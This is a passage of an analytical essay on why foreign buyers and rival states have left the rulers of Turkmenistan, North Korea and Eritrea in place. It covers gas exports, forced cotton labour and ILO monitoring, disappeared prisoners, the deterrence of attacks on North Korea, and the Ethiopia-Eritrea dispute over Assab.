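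The next losses came closer together. Gazprom stopped buying gas altogether in 2016. Turkmenistan also fell out with Iran that year over prices and unpaid bills, and cut off deliveries at the start of 2017. In *Crisis in Turkmenistan*, the Warsaw research institute OSW blamed mistakes in energy policy for the country's harmful dependence on China. This time the government had no second large buyer to turn to, and world gas prices had fallen along with oil prices.

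China now takes around 90 percent of Turkmenistan's gas exports, according to several independent estimates cited in an AFP report in Malay Mail. Turkmenistan doesn't publish the figures. The head of its state gas company said China had received more than 477 billion cubic meters (bcm) by October 1, 2026, according to Prime's Russian-language report *Turkmenistan Has Supplied China with More Than 477 Billion Cubic Meters of Gas in 17 Years* (2026). That averages about 28 bcm a year over 17 years, so the current rate of around 40 bcm must be well above the rate in the early years.

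Chinese customs recorded $8.41 billion of Turkmen pipeline gas in 2025, or about $1,300 for each inhabitant of Turkmenistan. That was 12.1 percent less than in 2024, and Russia overtook Turkmenistan as China's largest pipeline supplier, according to Radio Azatlyk's *Turkmenistan Loses First Place as China's Gas Supplier to Russia* (in Turkmen). A decade earlier, Bohr (2016) had described Turkmenistan as China's largest foreign supplier by a considerable margin. Abzal Narymbetov, an energy analyst, told AFP that China is "irreplaceable" for Turkmenistan, while Turkmenistan is one of several suppliers for China.

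### Who paid for the lost sales

Auyezov and Toksabay reported for Reuters that Turkmenistan's export revenue fell to between $8.0 billion and $8.5 billion in 2016 and 2017, about half its earlier level. The government kept the official exchange rate at its 2015 level of 3.5 manats to the dollar and restricted who could buy dollars at that rate. Everyone else had to use the black market, where the manat lost most of its value.

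| Date | Manats per dollar on the black market | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2016 | 7 | Auyezov and Toksabay |
| Start of 2018 | 13 to 14 | Auyezov and Toksabay |
| Later in 2018 | 17 to 18 | Auyezov and Toksabay |
| August 2018 | About 30 | OSW |
| March 2021 | 33 to 33.5 | RFE/RL |

RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the American government, recorded the 2021 rate during the pandemic, when closed borders had made shortages worse. By autumn 2026 the rate had recovered to 19 or 20, still more than five times the official rate.

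When the manat fell from 7 to 33 per dollar, the value of a monthly wage of 1,400 manats dropped from $200 to about $42. Living standards fell less than that because wages buy mostly local goods, but Turkmenistan imports much of its food and medicine. bne IntelliNews' *Turkmenistan is suffering an economic crisis of its own making* described breadlines, unpaid public wages and inflation that one estimate put at almost 300 percent. People needed identity cards to buy subsidized bread, and police stood outside the shops in the mornings, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Turkmenistan's Economy*. Berdymukhamedov ended free gas, electricity, water and salt from January 2019. The Times of Central Asia reports that he said people had become too well off to need them.

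People close to the ruler could do much better. OSW (2018) noted that the government still sold dollars at the official rate to those involved in priority projects, such as a pipeline through Afghanistan and the 2017 Asian Indoor Games in Ashgabat. At 3.5 manats to the dollar, a favored contractor could buy $1,000 for 3,500 manats and, if he resold the dollars at 18, get 18,000 manats. We don't know how many insiders did this, but the policy turned scarce dollars into a form of patronage, much as control of food rations had strengthened Saddam Hussein in Iraq.

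None of this loosened political control. In 2016 a new constitution lengthened the presidential term from five years to seven and removed the upper age limit for candidates. The government credited Berdymukhamedov with almost 98 percent of the vote in February 2017, and he passed the presidency to his son five years later. Reported food riots produced no organized opposition. Quarrels among senior officials would be hard to see from abroad, so the crisis might have strained the regime in ways that outsiders missed.

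### Did any buyer ask for reform?

Gazprom wanted cheaper gas and less of it, and Turkmenistan wanted Iran to pay its bills. Berdymukhamedov could not have brought Gazprom back by freeing prisoners or allowing an opposition party, so these cuts are weak evidence of whether a buyer with political aims could have won concessions from him.

Russia once had a political interest of its own in Turkmenistan, protecting residents who also held Russian citizenship, but it gave way on this in 2003. That April, Vladimir Putin and Saparmurat Niyazov signed a 25-year gas agreement and, on the same day, a protocol to end dual citizenship between their countries. Niyazov gave people with both passports two months to choose one. Russian politicians protested on behalf of those who risked losing their Russian citizenship or their homes, but the gas agreement stood.

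China's known disagreements with Turkmenistan have also been about money. Viktoria Panfilova, in the Russian newspaper *Nezavisimaya Gazeta*, links a long pause in their talks to Turkmenistan's insistence on a "fair price" and its reluctance to give foreign companies a share of the gas they extract. Turkmenistan let Abu Dhabi's state oil company compete with China's for one phase of its main gas field, and work on a fourth pipeline to China stopped. The crisis in the Persian Gulf then made China keener to buy gas that doesn't travel by sea. Hürriyet Daily News reports that China's state oil company began a new phase of the field in April 2026. Even a country with one main customer can bargain a little when that customer needs more gas, but this bargaining was about contracts.

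The alternatives to China are small or unfinished. Turkmenistan sent about 1.3 bcm of gas to Türkiye in 2025 by supplying Iran, which passed on an equal amount, according to the Iranian news agency Mehr. Eurasianet's *Turkmenistan Making Moves To Diversify Energy Exports* puts the first 153 kilometers of the pipeline through Afghanistan at about 80 percent complete. The official in charge declined to say when gas would reach Pakistan or India. A pipeline under the Caspian Sea to Azerbaijan, and from there to Europe, still lacks financing and an agreed seabed border.

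The Caspian pipeline matters because Europe is the only potential large customer that has made an agreement conditional on human rights in Turkmenistan. In 2019 the European Parliament withheld its approval of a partnership agreement until Turkmenistan met a list of conditions, including an end to forced labor. The refusal has done Turkmenistan little harm so far, because an interim agreement has covered its trade with the EU since 2010. Europe might also be less firm once it needed the gas. In 2022 the European Commission agreed to double gas imports from Azerbaijan, another authoritarian state.

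### How Turkmenistan gets its cotton picked

Cotton earns far less than gas, but it affects ordinary Turkmens more directly. The state sets each farmer's production quota and the price it will pay, and it can fine farmers who miss their quota or take their land. It also sends public employees to the fields between August and November. They have to pick cotton or pay a replacement, and those who refuse can lose pay or their jobs, according to *Leading the Fight Against State-Imposed Forced Labor* by the Cotton Campaign, a coalition of human rights groups, trade unions, investors and clothing industry bodies.

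The system works as a tax on people who can afford a replacement. *Turkmenistan Cotton Harvest* (Olzhbaekova, 2026) cites independent reporting that oil depot workers in 2026 paid about $19 a month out of wages of about $110. Bank employees paid $3.50 three times a week, or roughly $45 a month. A doctor quoted in Fergana's *Turkmenistan's Health Ministry Orders Doctors and Medical Staff to Join Cotton Harvest* said staff spent up to two-thirds of their salaries on replacements during the harvest season.

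Local officials push hard to meet harvest quotas because they depend on the ruler's favor, and they have more to fear from a missed target than from a nurse's complaint. In 2025, regional governors started the harvest weeks before the president announced it, rushing to report full quotas by Independence Day on September 27.

### The American ban and the monitors

In April 2016 the Cotton Campaign and other labor rights groups asked American customs to block Turkmen cotton. A 1930 law prohibited imports made with forced labor, and in February 2016 Congress had removed its exception for goods that American producers couldn't supply in sufficient quantity. On May 18, 2018, customs ordered its officers to hold any product containing Turkmen cotton (Crowell & Moring 2018). Importers of held goods must show that the goods contain no Turkmen cotton or ship them elsewhere.

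The order cost Turkmenistan little directly, since it had sold the United States only $13.8 million of goods of all kinds in 2017, according to Supply Chain Dive. Türkiye took an average of 84 percent of Turkmenistan's cotton exports between 2020 and 2023, and Turkish factories sew some of it into clothes for Western brands. Customs officers therefore have to trace cotton through several factories, often in different countries. The Cotton Campaign (2022) found Turkmen-made home textiles for sale on American retail sites, including Amazon, four years after the ban. Brands may have done as much as customs to keep Turkmen cotton out of shops. H&M stopped using it in 2016, and almost 150 brands and retailers have now pledged to do the same.

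In 2021 Turkmenistan agreed to work with the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency that oversees labor standards. ILO teams observed the harvest for the first time in 2023, and the government later signed a reform plan. The Cotton Campaign credits a decade of monitoring and lobbying for this change, which is plausible, although the campaign has an interest in saying so. The government may also have had in mind a coming EU ban on goods made with forced labor, which takes full effect in December 2027 and will matter more to Turkish clothing exporters than the American ban.

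The ILO's teams are not inspectors, people take part voluntarily, and the organization raises its concerns directly with the government, as it explained in Forbidden Stories' *ILO's full answer to our questions* (2025). This arrangement got foreign observers into the fields but also gave the government a chance to influence what they saw.

Some conditions in the cotton harvest improved in 2024. The government banned people under 18 from picking cotton, according to International IDEA, an intergovernmental organization that studies democracy. It also raised pay, and 71 percent of the pickers interviewed by the International Labour Organization (ILO) earned more than one manat per kilogram, up from 12 percent in 2023, according to Progres.Online's *ILO Observations on the 2024 Turkmenistan Cotton Harvest*. Authorities sent fewer teachers and doctors to the fields. But only some schools and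 hospitals exempted them, according to Fergana's *Human Rights Groups Again Report Mass Forced Cotton Harvesting in Turkmenistan*, and other public workers still had to pick cotton or pay.

### What the monitors found in 2025

The 2025 monitoring ran from August 28 to November 4 in all five regions. Observers visited fields and interviewed 1,611 pickers, 458 farmers and 1,415 public employees, as well as local officials and farm managers. To keep children safe, they didn't interview them and relied on what they saw and what adults told them. The Times of Central Asia's *ILO Reports Rise in Child Labor in Turkmenistan's Cotton Fields* (2026) gives most of the results in the table, and Progres.Online and Just Style, a clothing trade publication, supply the rest.

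| Finding | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Field visits where observers saw children picking | 23% | 38% |
| Farmers who reported children in the fields | 17% | 34% |
| Pickers who reported children in the fields | 11% | 20% |
| Public employees who said they had picked cotton | 12% | 12% |
| Farmers who had seen public employees in their fields | 20% | 15%, including soldiers |
| Visits with interference by officials | 23% | 35% |
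| Pickers paid less than the official minimum | 29% | 13% |
| Pickers with a written contract | 22% | 7% |

The ILO warned that its sample was not representative, so these figures can't be used to estimate how common child labor or forced labor is across the country. But the observers, farmers and pickers all reported a large rise in child labor, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Differences in which farms the observers visited might account for part of the rise.

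Better pay may have contributed to child labor. Pickers earn by the kilogram, so a higher rate gives families more reason to have their children help. Public employees who pay for replacements also create work for poor families, and in 2026 independent reporters found replacement pickers as young as 12. Raising adult pay could therefore draw more children into the fields unless poor households have enough money and the age limit can be enforced.

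The evidence on adults is mixed. Cotton Campaign's *Turkmenistan Cotton* (2026) reported that the government had undone the modest progress of 2024 and again forced every category of public employee to pick cotton or pay. The ILO's interviews show no such increase. About 170 (12 percent) of the 1,415 public employees interviewed had picked cotton, and only about 30 of those said that an employer, an official or a farmers' association had recruited them.

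The Cotton Campaign's account seems more accurate, though its informants work in secret and nobody can check how typical their experiences are. The ILO's question about picking misses people who paid to stay away. In Dashoguz, a northern region, officials were present at 62 percent of interviews with public employees, and few people would accuse their employer in front of an official. Interference also increased between the two years, which could hide a rise in forced labor. Together, the two accounts establish that forced picking continued in 2025, but the size of the reversal is less certain.

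### The hearing of June 2026 and the harvest that followed

In June 2026 the ILO committee that reviews how countries apply labor conventions examined Turkmenistan for the fifth time. Deputy labor minister Halbibi Tachjanova told it that the government had changed the Labor Code to ban all forced and child labor. She said that inspectors had found violations in 2,352 of 3,867 inspections in 2025, and that a presidential decree against forced picking was in draft. Her figures covered labor inspections generally, so they don't show that anyone was punished for sending teachers to the fields.

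Ruslan Myatiev, who edits the exile news outlet Turkmen.News, told the committee that the government had already promised, in its agreement with the ILO, to make a public statement against forced labor but had not done so. He added that official trade unions collected the replacement money and drew up lists of workers to send. Turkmen.News' *ILO Urges Turkmenistan to Eliminate Forced Labor* therefore partly reports its own editor's testimony, but The Times of Central Asia's *ILO Urges Turkmenistan to Abolish Cotton Quota System* (2026) agrees with it on the main points. Even the committee's employer representative criticized the government's interference with the monitors.

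The committee asked Turkmenistan to abolish compulsory quotas, give victims a remedy and report concrete results by September 1. The EU urged Turkmenistan to issue the decree as a priority and reminded it of the 2027 import ban, according to *ILC114* (2026), a statement by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. The EU is also funding a €2 million ILO project in Turkmenistan, so it is offering the country help while threatening its cotton exports.

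The harvest began on September 9 with a national target of about 1.25 million tons. President Serdar Berdymukhamedov had approved the production plan in December 2025, months before the hearing, according to Turkmenportal's *The President of Turkmenistan approved a cotton production plan for 2026* (2025). Turkmen.News documented forced mobilization in four of the five regions. One conscript said his commander kept the money soldiers earned picking cotton. According to Radio Azattyq, RFE/RL's Kazakh service, the army sent soldiers out in matching black clothes instead of uniforms in Dashoguz, and made soldiers in Ahal sign statements that they had volunteered.

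These accounts rest partly on anonymous sources. If they are right, foreign scrutiny has given officials a reason to disguise forced labor to satisfy monitors and buyers. Pressure has changed what the government is willing to do openly, but the quotas that create the demand for forced pickers remain.

### Why did Uzbekistan change?

Uzbekistan once had a much larger version of the same system but has largely ended forced picking. Activists began organizing a boycott of its cotton in the 2000s, and more than 300 brands eventually joined. The European Parliament rejected a textile trade agreement with Uzbekistan in 2011, and the World Bank later made farm loans conditional on the absence of forced labor.

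Islam Karimov, who had ruled Uzbekistan since before independence, made one important concession under this pressure. From about 2012 his government mostly stopped sending young schoolchildren to the fields. But it replaced them with older students and public employees, and kept the quotas.

Karimov died in September 2016. His successor, Shavkat Mirziyoyev, ordered teachers, doctors and students home from the harvest in 2017, raised pickers' pay and made forced labor a crime. He abolished the state cotton quota in 2020, at least officially. The ILO found that 99 percent of pickers in the 2021 harvest had worked voluntarily, and the Cotton Campaign ended its boycott in March 2022.

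The boycott had been running for years before Karimov died, which suggests that the change of ruler mattered more than any increase in pressure. Pressure probably still influenced Mirziyoyev's choices. He wanted foreign investment and better access to European markets for Uzbek clothing, and the boycott hindered both. He could also blame forced labor on his predecessor. In 2021 the EU gave Uzbekistan lower tariffs, a reward for reform that Mirziyoyev could point to.

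The Berdymukhamedovs have less to gain from the same bargain than Uzbekistan's leaders did. Turkmenistan earns much more from gas than from cotton, and Türkiye keeps buying its yarn whatever Western brands do. Serdar, who became president in 2022, is not free to disown the old system, because he inherited it from his father, who still holds power. Turkmenistan also began working with the ILO before he took office, so the change of president can't explain that step. Uzbekistan's example therefore gives some reason to keep up pressure until a successor arrives who wants something from abroad, but no reason to expect much before then.

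Uzbekistan's reform also did not reach the farmers. Human Rights Watch and the Uzbek Forum for Human Rights interviewed 75 of them for a report described in Human Rights Watch's *Uzbekistan* (2026). Local authorities still set quotas for cotton and wheat, and threaten or seize the land of farmers who miss them. RFE/RL also found public employees in Uzbek fields more recently, in *Forced Labor In Central Asian Cotton Fields Disrupts Schools, Hospitals*. The government changed most in its treatment of the pickers, the subject of the boycott's main demand.

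### The prisoners who disappeared

Foreigners have won even less for the Turkmens who vanished in prison. In November 2002 the government said that gunmen had fired on Niyazov's motorcade, and it arrested dozens of people, who received long sentences in closed trials. One of them, the former foreign minister Boris Shikhmuradov, confessed on television and received a life sentence. His family has had no letter or visit since. Prove They Are Alive!, a campaign that human rights groups started in 2013, has documented more than 160 such cases, including officials who later fell out of favor and people convicted of religious extremism.

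Ten members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) ordered an investigation within weeks of the arrests, but Turkmenistan refused to admit the investigator, the French lawyer Emmanuel Decaux. In 2014 the UN Human Rights Committee found that the state had forcibly disappeared Shikhmuradov and told it to release him or explain what had happened to him. In 2019 the European Parliament included the cases of the disappeared prisoners in its conditions for the partnership agreement.

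The authorities have given very little information about the prisoners. When Gurbanguly Berdymukhamedov was asked about two former foreign ministers, Shikhmuradov and Batyr Berdiev, at Columbia University in 2007, he said he was sure they were alive but offered no proof. In 2017 and 2018 the authorities returned a few prisoners' bodies to their families, including that of Tirkish Tyrmyev, a former head of the border troops. Those families at least learned what had happened to their relatives, though campaigners can't show that their work led to the returns.

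The government could easily prove that a prisoner is alive, so its silence may mean that many are dead. Admitting that would raise questions about who killed them or let them die, and some would have died under the present ruling family. Ending forced cotton picking would be expensive but would not expose the family to murder charges. No buyer of Turkmen gas has publicly made a contract depend on an answer about the prisoners.

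## Why have rival and protecting states left these rulers in place?

Buyers of Turkmen gas have bargained over prices and never over political freedom. States with armies near the three countries have shown little more interest in how the rulers govern. Attacking North Korea would do its enemies too much harm. Ethiopia has invaded Eritrea once and may do so again, but its quarrel is over territory and security. No state has much reason to attack Turkmenistan. Protecting states have also helped keep the rulers in power, above all in North Korea, where China and the Soviet Union backed the first Kim, and China and Russia back the third.

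### Why nobody attacks North Korea

About half of South Korea's 52 million people live in and around Seoul, and the city center is about 50 kilometers from the border. North Korea keeps long-range guns and rocket launchers dug into the hills on its side. Only some of its artillery can reach the city, and American and South Korean forces would start destroying those guns as soon as they fired. But even a few hours of shelling could kill thousands of people, and any government that attacks North Korea has to accept that risk.

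The United States had reasons to strike long before North Korea had nuclear weapons. In January 1968 North Korea seized an American spy ship, the *Pueblo*, and held its crew for 11 months. In April 1969 North Korean fighters shot down an American reconnaissance plane, killing all 31 men aboard. Lyndon Johnson and Richard Nixon each considered retaliating but decided against it, partly because they feared a second Asian war while the United States was still fighting in Vietnam.

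The United States came closest to attacking North Korea in June 1994, during the dispute over plutonium that led to the Agreed Framework. Defense Secretary William Perry had a plan to bomb the Yongbyon site. He was confident it would destroy the reactor without spreading much radiation, but he worried about what would follow. Commanders had told President Bill Clinton that a war could cause 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in its first 90 days. General Gary Luck, who led the American forces in Korea, thought a full-scale war might kill a million people.

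Perry set the strike aside and recommended sanctions, with more troops in case North Korea responded by going to war. Clinton was discussing those reinforcements on June 16 when Jimmy Carter telephoned from Pyongyang to say that Kim Il Sung would freeze the nuclear program. Fear of war explains why Clinton did not bomb Yongbyon, but he was still willing to risk war with sanctions and reinforcements.

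The alliance with China makes removing Kim more dangerous. Under a treaty of July 1961, each country must give the other military help at once if a third state attacks it. China has never said exactly when it would honor this, and in 2017 *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, argued that China should stay neutral if North Korea struck first but step in if the United States and South Korea tried to overthrow the regime. The editorial did not commit the government, but China sent its army in 1950, when American-led forces approached its border. Anyone planning to remove Kim has to allow for it doing so again.

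Nuclear weapons have made attacking North Korea even more dangerous. An attacker with a 95 percent chance of destroying each warhead before North Korea could use it would have about a 60 percent chance of destroying an entire arsenal of ten. With the roughly 60 warheads that SIPRI now estimates, that chance would be under 5 percent, and on average three would survive. The real odds depend on whether the attacker knows where the warheads are, and one hit on a storage site might destroy several at once.

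Sheena Chestnut Greitens, a political scientist at the University of Texas, argues in Persuasion's *Why North Korea Survives* that Pyongyang clearly regards nuclear weapons as key to the regime's survival. She adds that no state has voluntarily given up its warheads unless its regime changed or was transformed. But nuclear weapons cannot explain how the regime survived its first decades. North Korea did not test a bomb until 2006, and nobody invaded between the 1953 armistice and that test.

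### Ethiopia's war with Eritrea

Eritrea has no comparable deterrent, and it has fought a full-scale war with Ethiopia, its much larger neighbor. In May 1998 Eritrean troops occupied Badme, a small border town that Ethiopia administered. Ethiopia retook it in February 1999, and in May 2000 its army broke through Eritrean lines and occupied much of western Eritrea. The war killed tens of thousands of people, according to Reuters' *Ethiopia and Eritrea amass forces along border, heightening war fears, sources say* (2026).

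Ethiopia's prime minister, Meles Zenawi, then halted the advance, saying that his country had recovered its land, and the two governments signed a ceasefire in June. Some of his colleagues wanted to go further. They and Meles disagreed about how much of a threat Isaias still posed to Ethiopia, and Isaias's treatment of Eritreans had little to do with the dispute.

Defeat nevertheless endangered Isaias more than any sanctions have. In May 2001, 15 senior members of his party published an open letter criticizing his leadership and calling on him to put the constitution into effect. In September he arrested the 11 within his reach who had not backed down. The lost war had split his key supporters, but Ethiopia did nothing to help the critics, and he kept control of the security services.

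The December 2000 peace agreement left the border to an international commission, whose ruling both governments had promised to accept. On April 13, 2002, the commission placed Badme in Eritrea, but Ethiopia kept control of the town for years. Africa Confidential's *Abiy draws a line at Assab as Badme flares* (2026) notes that Eritrea, for its part, refused to work with Ethiopia on marking the border and rejected the commission's award of another area, Egela, to Ethiopia.

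The United States, the European Union and the Organization of African Unity, the African Union's predecessor, had witnessed the agreement, but none made Ethiopia comply. The United States wanted Ethiopia's help against Islamist groups in Somalia. The stalemate gave Isaias a genuine grievance, which he used to justify keeping conscripts in uniform.

### The dispute over Assab

Since 2023 Ethiopia and Eritrea have quarreled mainly over access to the sea rather than over Badme. Assab, a port in southern Eritrea less than 100 kilometers from the Bab el-Mandeb Strait, handled most of Ethiopia's fuel when Eritrea was an Ethiopian province. Ethiopia lost its coast when Eritrea became independent and lost the use of Assab when war broke out in 1998. It now sends almost all its trade through Djibouti, at an estimated cost of $1.5 billion to $2 billion a year, although Djibouti's port authority says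 its own revenue is only about $400 million. Mereja Media's *Assab and the Red Sea dispute explained* gives these figures and notes that the border commission dealt only with the land border, so its ruling gives Ethiopia no claim to the port.

Relations between Ethiopia and Eritrea broke down completely in the autumn of 2026. After fighting resumed in Tigray in September, witnesses and Ethiopia's government told Reuters that Eritrean troops had crossed the border to help the Tigrayan rebels, whom they had fought in the last war. Eritrea denied it. The Rio Times' *Why Ethiopia and Eritrea Are Near War in 2026* (2026) reports that on October 1 Ethiopia expelled ten Eritrean diplomats and ordered its own embassy in Asmara to close, and that Eritrea cut diplomatic ties the same day. Ethiopia then told the Security Council that it was acting in self-defense.

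Both armies then moved closer to the border. ACLED, an organization that monitors armed conflicts, reported that Ethiopian drones had targeted probable Eritrean positions near Badme on November 12, and that Eritrean troops retook the town around November 15, after about a month in which no army had held it. allAfrica's *Overnight Drone, Artillery Strikes Reported Around Badme Amid Ethiopian, Eritrean Military Buildup* (2026) includes residents' accounts of drone strikes and shelling around Badme through the night of November 18. Neither country has declared war, and a person close to a militia on the Ethiopian government's side told Reuters that the two armies had not clashed directly.

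Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed told Ethiopia's parliament on November 26 that he did not intend to invade Eritrea. Arab News' *Fears of an Ethiopian-Eritrean clash after renewed border tensions* (2026) reports that he wants Eritrea to stop arming Ethiopia's enemies and to work with Ethiopia on development. In the same speech he warned that "destruction will fall upon Eritrea" if it did not change course, as Mereja reports. His generals have been blunter, if Eritrea quotes them accurately. Mereja Media's *Eritrea publishes Ethiopian generals’ words on Assab* (2026) describes a list of remarks published by Eritrea's information ministry, in which Ethiopia's deputy chief of staff calls Assab "our ultimate destination". Mereja Media could not check the context of the remarks.

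Abiy's two demands concern the port and Eritrea's help for the rebels, not national service, political prisoners or elections. He may want Isaias gone, since Eritrea's information minister has accused Ethiopia of backing armed Eritrean exiles to bring about regime change. Even so, a successor who gave way on both demands would probably satisfy him, however that successor governed.

Ethiopia has about 35 times as many people as Eritrea, so fear of the Eritrean army is probably not the only thing stopping it from invading. It is also fighting insurgents at home, and Eritrea has drawn closer to Egypt and Sudan. Seizing the port of Assab would break the principle that African states keep their colonial borders, and shipping companies might avoid the port for years afterward. If war did come, it could topple Isaias as a side effect, much as Tanzania's counterattack removed Idi Amin.

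### Why Turkmenistan has no enemy

Turkmenistan calls itself permanently neutral and has pledged not to join military alliances or host foreign bases. The UN General Assembly recognized this status in December 1995 and asked other states to respect the country's independence and borders, but none of them promised to defend it. Germany invaded Belgium in 1914 even though the great powers had guaranteed Belgian neutrality by treaty, so a General Assembly resolution would hardly stop a determined invader.

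Neutrality has protected Turkmenistan mainly because its rulers have used it to avoid giving anyone a reason to attack. They have no nuclear program and have not armed rebels abroad. They dealt with the Taliban in the 1990s and again after 2021, and in between they let American supply flights use their airspace. Their most serious territorial dispute was with Azerbaijan over a Caspian oil and gas field, and in January 2021 the two governments agreed to develop it together.

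An invader would also gain little. The gas is valuable only if it can reach a buyer, and most of it travels through Uzbekistan and Kazakhstan to China. All three countries benefit from the present arrangement, whoever governs in Ashgabat. The only remaining reason to intervene is the family's treatment of its people, and no government has proposed going to war over that.

### How two backers helped Kim Il Sung

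The North Korean regime took shape under Soviet occupation. Song and Wright argue that having two foreign backers, the Soviet Union and then China as well, helped Kim Il Sung concentrate power in his own hands.

A new dictator usually has to be careful about purging his army's best commanders, because the army will fight less well and those who remain may turn on him. Soviet occupation troops had already removed the danger that the army would turn on Kim in 1945 and 1946. They ordered the Korean security groups formed after the Japanese surrender to hand over their weapons, and disarmed perhaps 2,000 Korean soldiers who arrived from China after fighting beside the Chinese Communists. The Soviets then let Kim build a new force, so he started with control of all the armed Koreans in the Soviet zone.

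In December 1950, China's army was leading the fight against American-led forces, so Kim Il Sung could risk dismissing Mu Chong, the general with the closest Chinese ties. He also demoted three commanders from his own guerrilla group. The joint command with the Chinese began only in January 1951, so any Chinese officer who wanted to plot against Kim would have had to do so with commanders who had just taken up their posts.

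Having two backers also made it harder for either one to remove Kim Il Sung. When party leaders with Soviet and Chinese ties failed to unseat him in August 1956, Moscow sent Anastas Mikoyan to Pyongyang and Beijing sent Peng Dehuai, its former commander in Korea. They demanded that Kim reinstate the men he had expelled. Two months earlier, Mikoyan had secured the resignation of Hungary's party leader, Mátyás Rákosi, in Budapest. In Pyongyang he needed Chinese consent, because China still had more than 400,000 soldiers in the country, and Mao Zedong warned the Soviets not to try to topple Kim. Kim promised to stop the purges and then resumed them. By the time the Chinese troops left in March 1958, almost nobody who could challenge him remained.

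Song and Wright study only one country and leave it to others to test their argument elsewhere. Chinese records that might show what the plotters asked of Beijing are not available. The plotters were also divided and had failed to win over the head of the political police, so they might have lost even with a single foreign backer. The contrast with Hungary supports the argument but adds only one case. A simpler explanation is that both governments wanted a stable buffer between themselves and the American troops in South Korea. Song and Wright accept that this mattered, and suggest that it outweighed any wish to restrain Kim.

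### Why China limits its pressure

Chinese leaders have much the same priorities today. China shares a border of about 1,400 kilometers with North Korea and supplies much of its oil. Cutting off the oil would probably do more damage than all the UN sanctions, but it might also bring down the regime. Large numbers of refugees could then cross the border, and the nuclear weapons might be left unguarded. South Korea, where the United States keeps about 28,500 troops, might absorb the North and bring an American ally up to the Chinese border. China went to war in 1950 to prevent that.

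China fears Kim's collapse, so it applies pressure that hurts his regime without threatening it. It voted for every round of UN sanctions and helped cut off most of North Korea's legal exports, but the Security Council capped the country's oil supply rather than cutting it off. Kim knows this, so a Chinese threat to go further is hard to believe.

Kim Jong Un has also removed people whom China might have preferred to him. In December 2013 he executed his uncle, Jang Song Thaek, who had managed much of the country's business with China, on charges that included selling resources too cheaply. In February 2017 assassins used a nerve agent to kill Kim's half-brother, Kim Jong Nam, who had lived for years in the Chinese territory of Macau, at an airport in Malaysia. North Korea denied responsibility. Beijing can no longer turn to either man as a replacement, whether or not it ever considered doing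 so. Mu Chong's dismissal in 1950 had the same effect.

### What Russia has added since 2024

The war in Ukraine gave Kim a second backer again, Russia. On June 19, 2024, he and Vladimir Putin signed a treaty in Pyongyang. Under Article 4, if an armed invasion puts one country in a state of war, the other must immediately give it military and other help by all the means it has. The article resembles a clause in North Korea's 1961 treaty with the Soviet Union, which lapsed in the 1990s. North Korean soldiers joined the fighting in Russia's Kursk region in late 2024, and both governments later cited the new treaty to justify the deployment.

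Besides money and a veto at the UN, Russia has given North Korea military help that makes it harder to attack. The MSMT, the eleven-government monitoring team, reported in 2025 that Russia had supplied air-defense equipment and jamming systems. It also said that Russian data from missile strikes on Ukraine had helped make North Korea's ballistic missiles more accurate. All eleven governments oppose both countries, but North Korea would be expected to want such equipment in return for its shells and troops.

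Russian support also reduces China's leverage over Kim, because Chinese pressure would now push him closer to Moscow. His grandfather also used the rivalry between Moscow and Beijing, signing defense treaties with both five days apart in July 1961.

Nobody knows whether Russia would fight for Kim. Russia did not save Assad in 2024, and neither Russia nor China sent forces to defend Nicolás Maduro or Ali Khamenei in 2026, though neither had promised to. Putin may also value Kim less once the war in Ukraine ends and he needs fewer shells. Russia's defense treaty with North Korea still helps Kim because his enemies have to consider that Putin might honor it.

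### The rulers whom foreign force did reach

Foreign armed forces have helped remove several rulers. What happened to the regime afterward varied a great deal.

| Ruler | Foreign force | The ruler | The regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saddam Hussein, Iraq | American-led invasion, March 2003 | American soldiers caught him in December 2003, and Iraq's new government hanged him in 2006 | Ended; the occupation authorities banned his party and dissolved the army |
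| Muammar Gaddafi, Libya | Western and Arab air campaign in support of rebels, from March 2011 | Rebels killed him in October 2011 | Ended; armed groups later fought over the country |
| Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela | American raid on Caracas, January 2026 | Pleaded not guilty to drug charges in New York | Vice-president took over and was still governing in late October 2026 |
| Ali Khamenei, Iran | American and Israeli strikes, February 28, 2026 | Killed in the strikes | Senior clerics chose his son eight days later; still in place in late November 2026 |

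In Venezuela, most of the people around Maduro stayed in office after his capture. Delcy Rodríguez, his vice-president, took the oath two days later, and the interior and defense ministers kept their posts, according to El Comercio's *Delcy Rodríguez comienza a gobernar bajo presión de cumplir las demandas energéticas* (in Spanish). By late October she was promising elections but would not set a date, although the US State Department had said that she should leave the presidency in 2027, according to MercoPress' *Soy la persona adecuada* (2026, in Spanish). Her government has been negotiating with the opposition since August, so the regime may still end by agreement, although the raid did not end it.

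Iran's new leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, has not appeared in public since he took office. Hafezi and McDowall (2026), in *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability*, report that he did not send even a written message to his father's main funeral ceremonies. He did issue one to a volunteer militia in November. It is unclear who holds power, and ABP Live's *Who Controls Iran After Khamenei?* (2026) describes growing influence for the Revolutionary Guards, the military force that protects the system. Parchizadeh (2026), in *Iran after Khamenei*, argues that Iran's leaders had spent decades preparing for the sudden loss of the supreme leader. The constitution set out how to replace him, and the security services had parallel chains of command.

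Hostile ground forces captured the capital in Iraq and Libya, while in Venezuela and Iran the attackers removed one man and left his army and officials in place. That difference probably explains much of why the first two governments fell and the other two survived. But Saddam and Gaddafi had also kept power within a small circle of relatives and loyalists, while Iran had a formal procedure for choosing a new leader. Four cases are too few to separate the two explanations. Venezuela suggests that the method of attack matters, because Maduro's government survived his capture even though he had no heir with Khamenei's kind of institutional backing.

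Killing or capturing Kim Jong Un might therefore leave the North Korean regime standing, as the natural deaths of his father and grandfather did. It would also risk nuclear retaliation, which the raid on Caracas did not. A North Korean law of September 2022 orders an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command of the country's nuclear forces. Nobody outside the country knows whether the army could or would carry out such a strike, but the law seems designed to deter this kind of attack.

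Gaddafi agreed in December 2003 to give up Libya's nuclear program. In March 2011, days after the bombing of Libya began, North Korea's foreign ministry said that the disarmament had been a trick to make the country easier to attack. Gaddafi had been years away from a working weapon, so he gave up much less protection than the ministry implied. But Iraq, Libya, Venezuela and Iran had no nuclear weapons when foreign forces attacked them, whereas North Korea does have them.

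### What rivals will fight over

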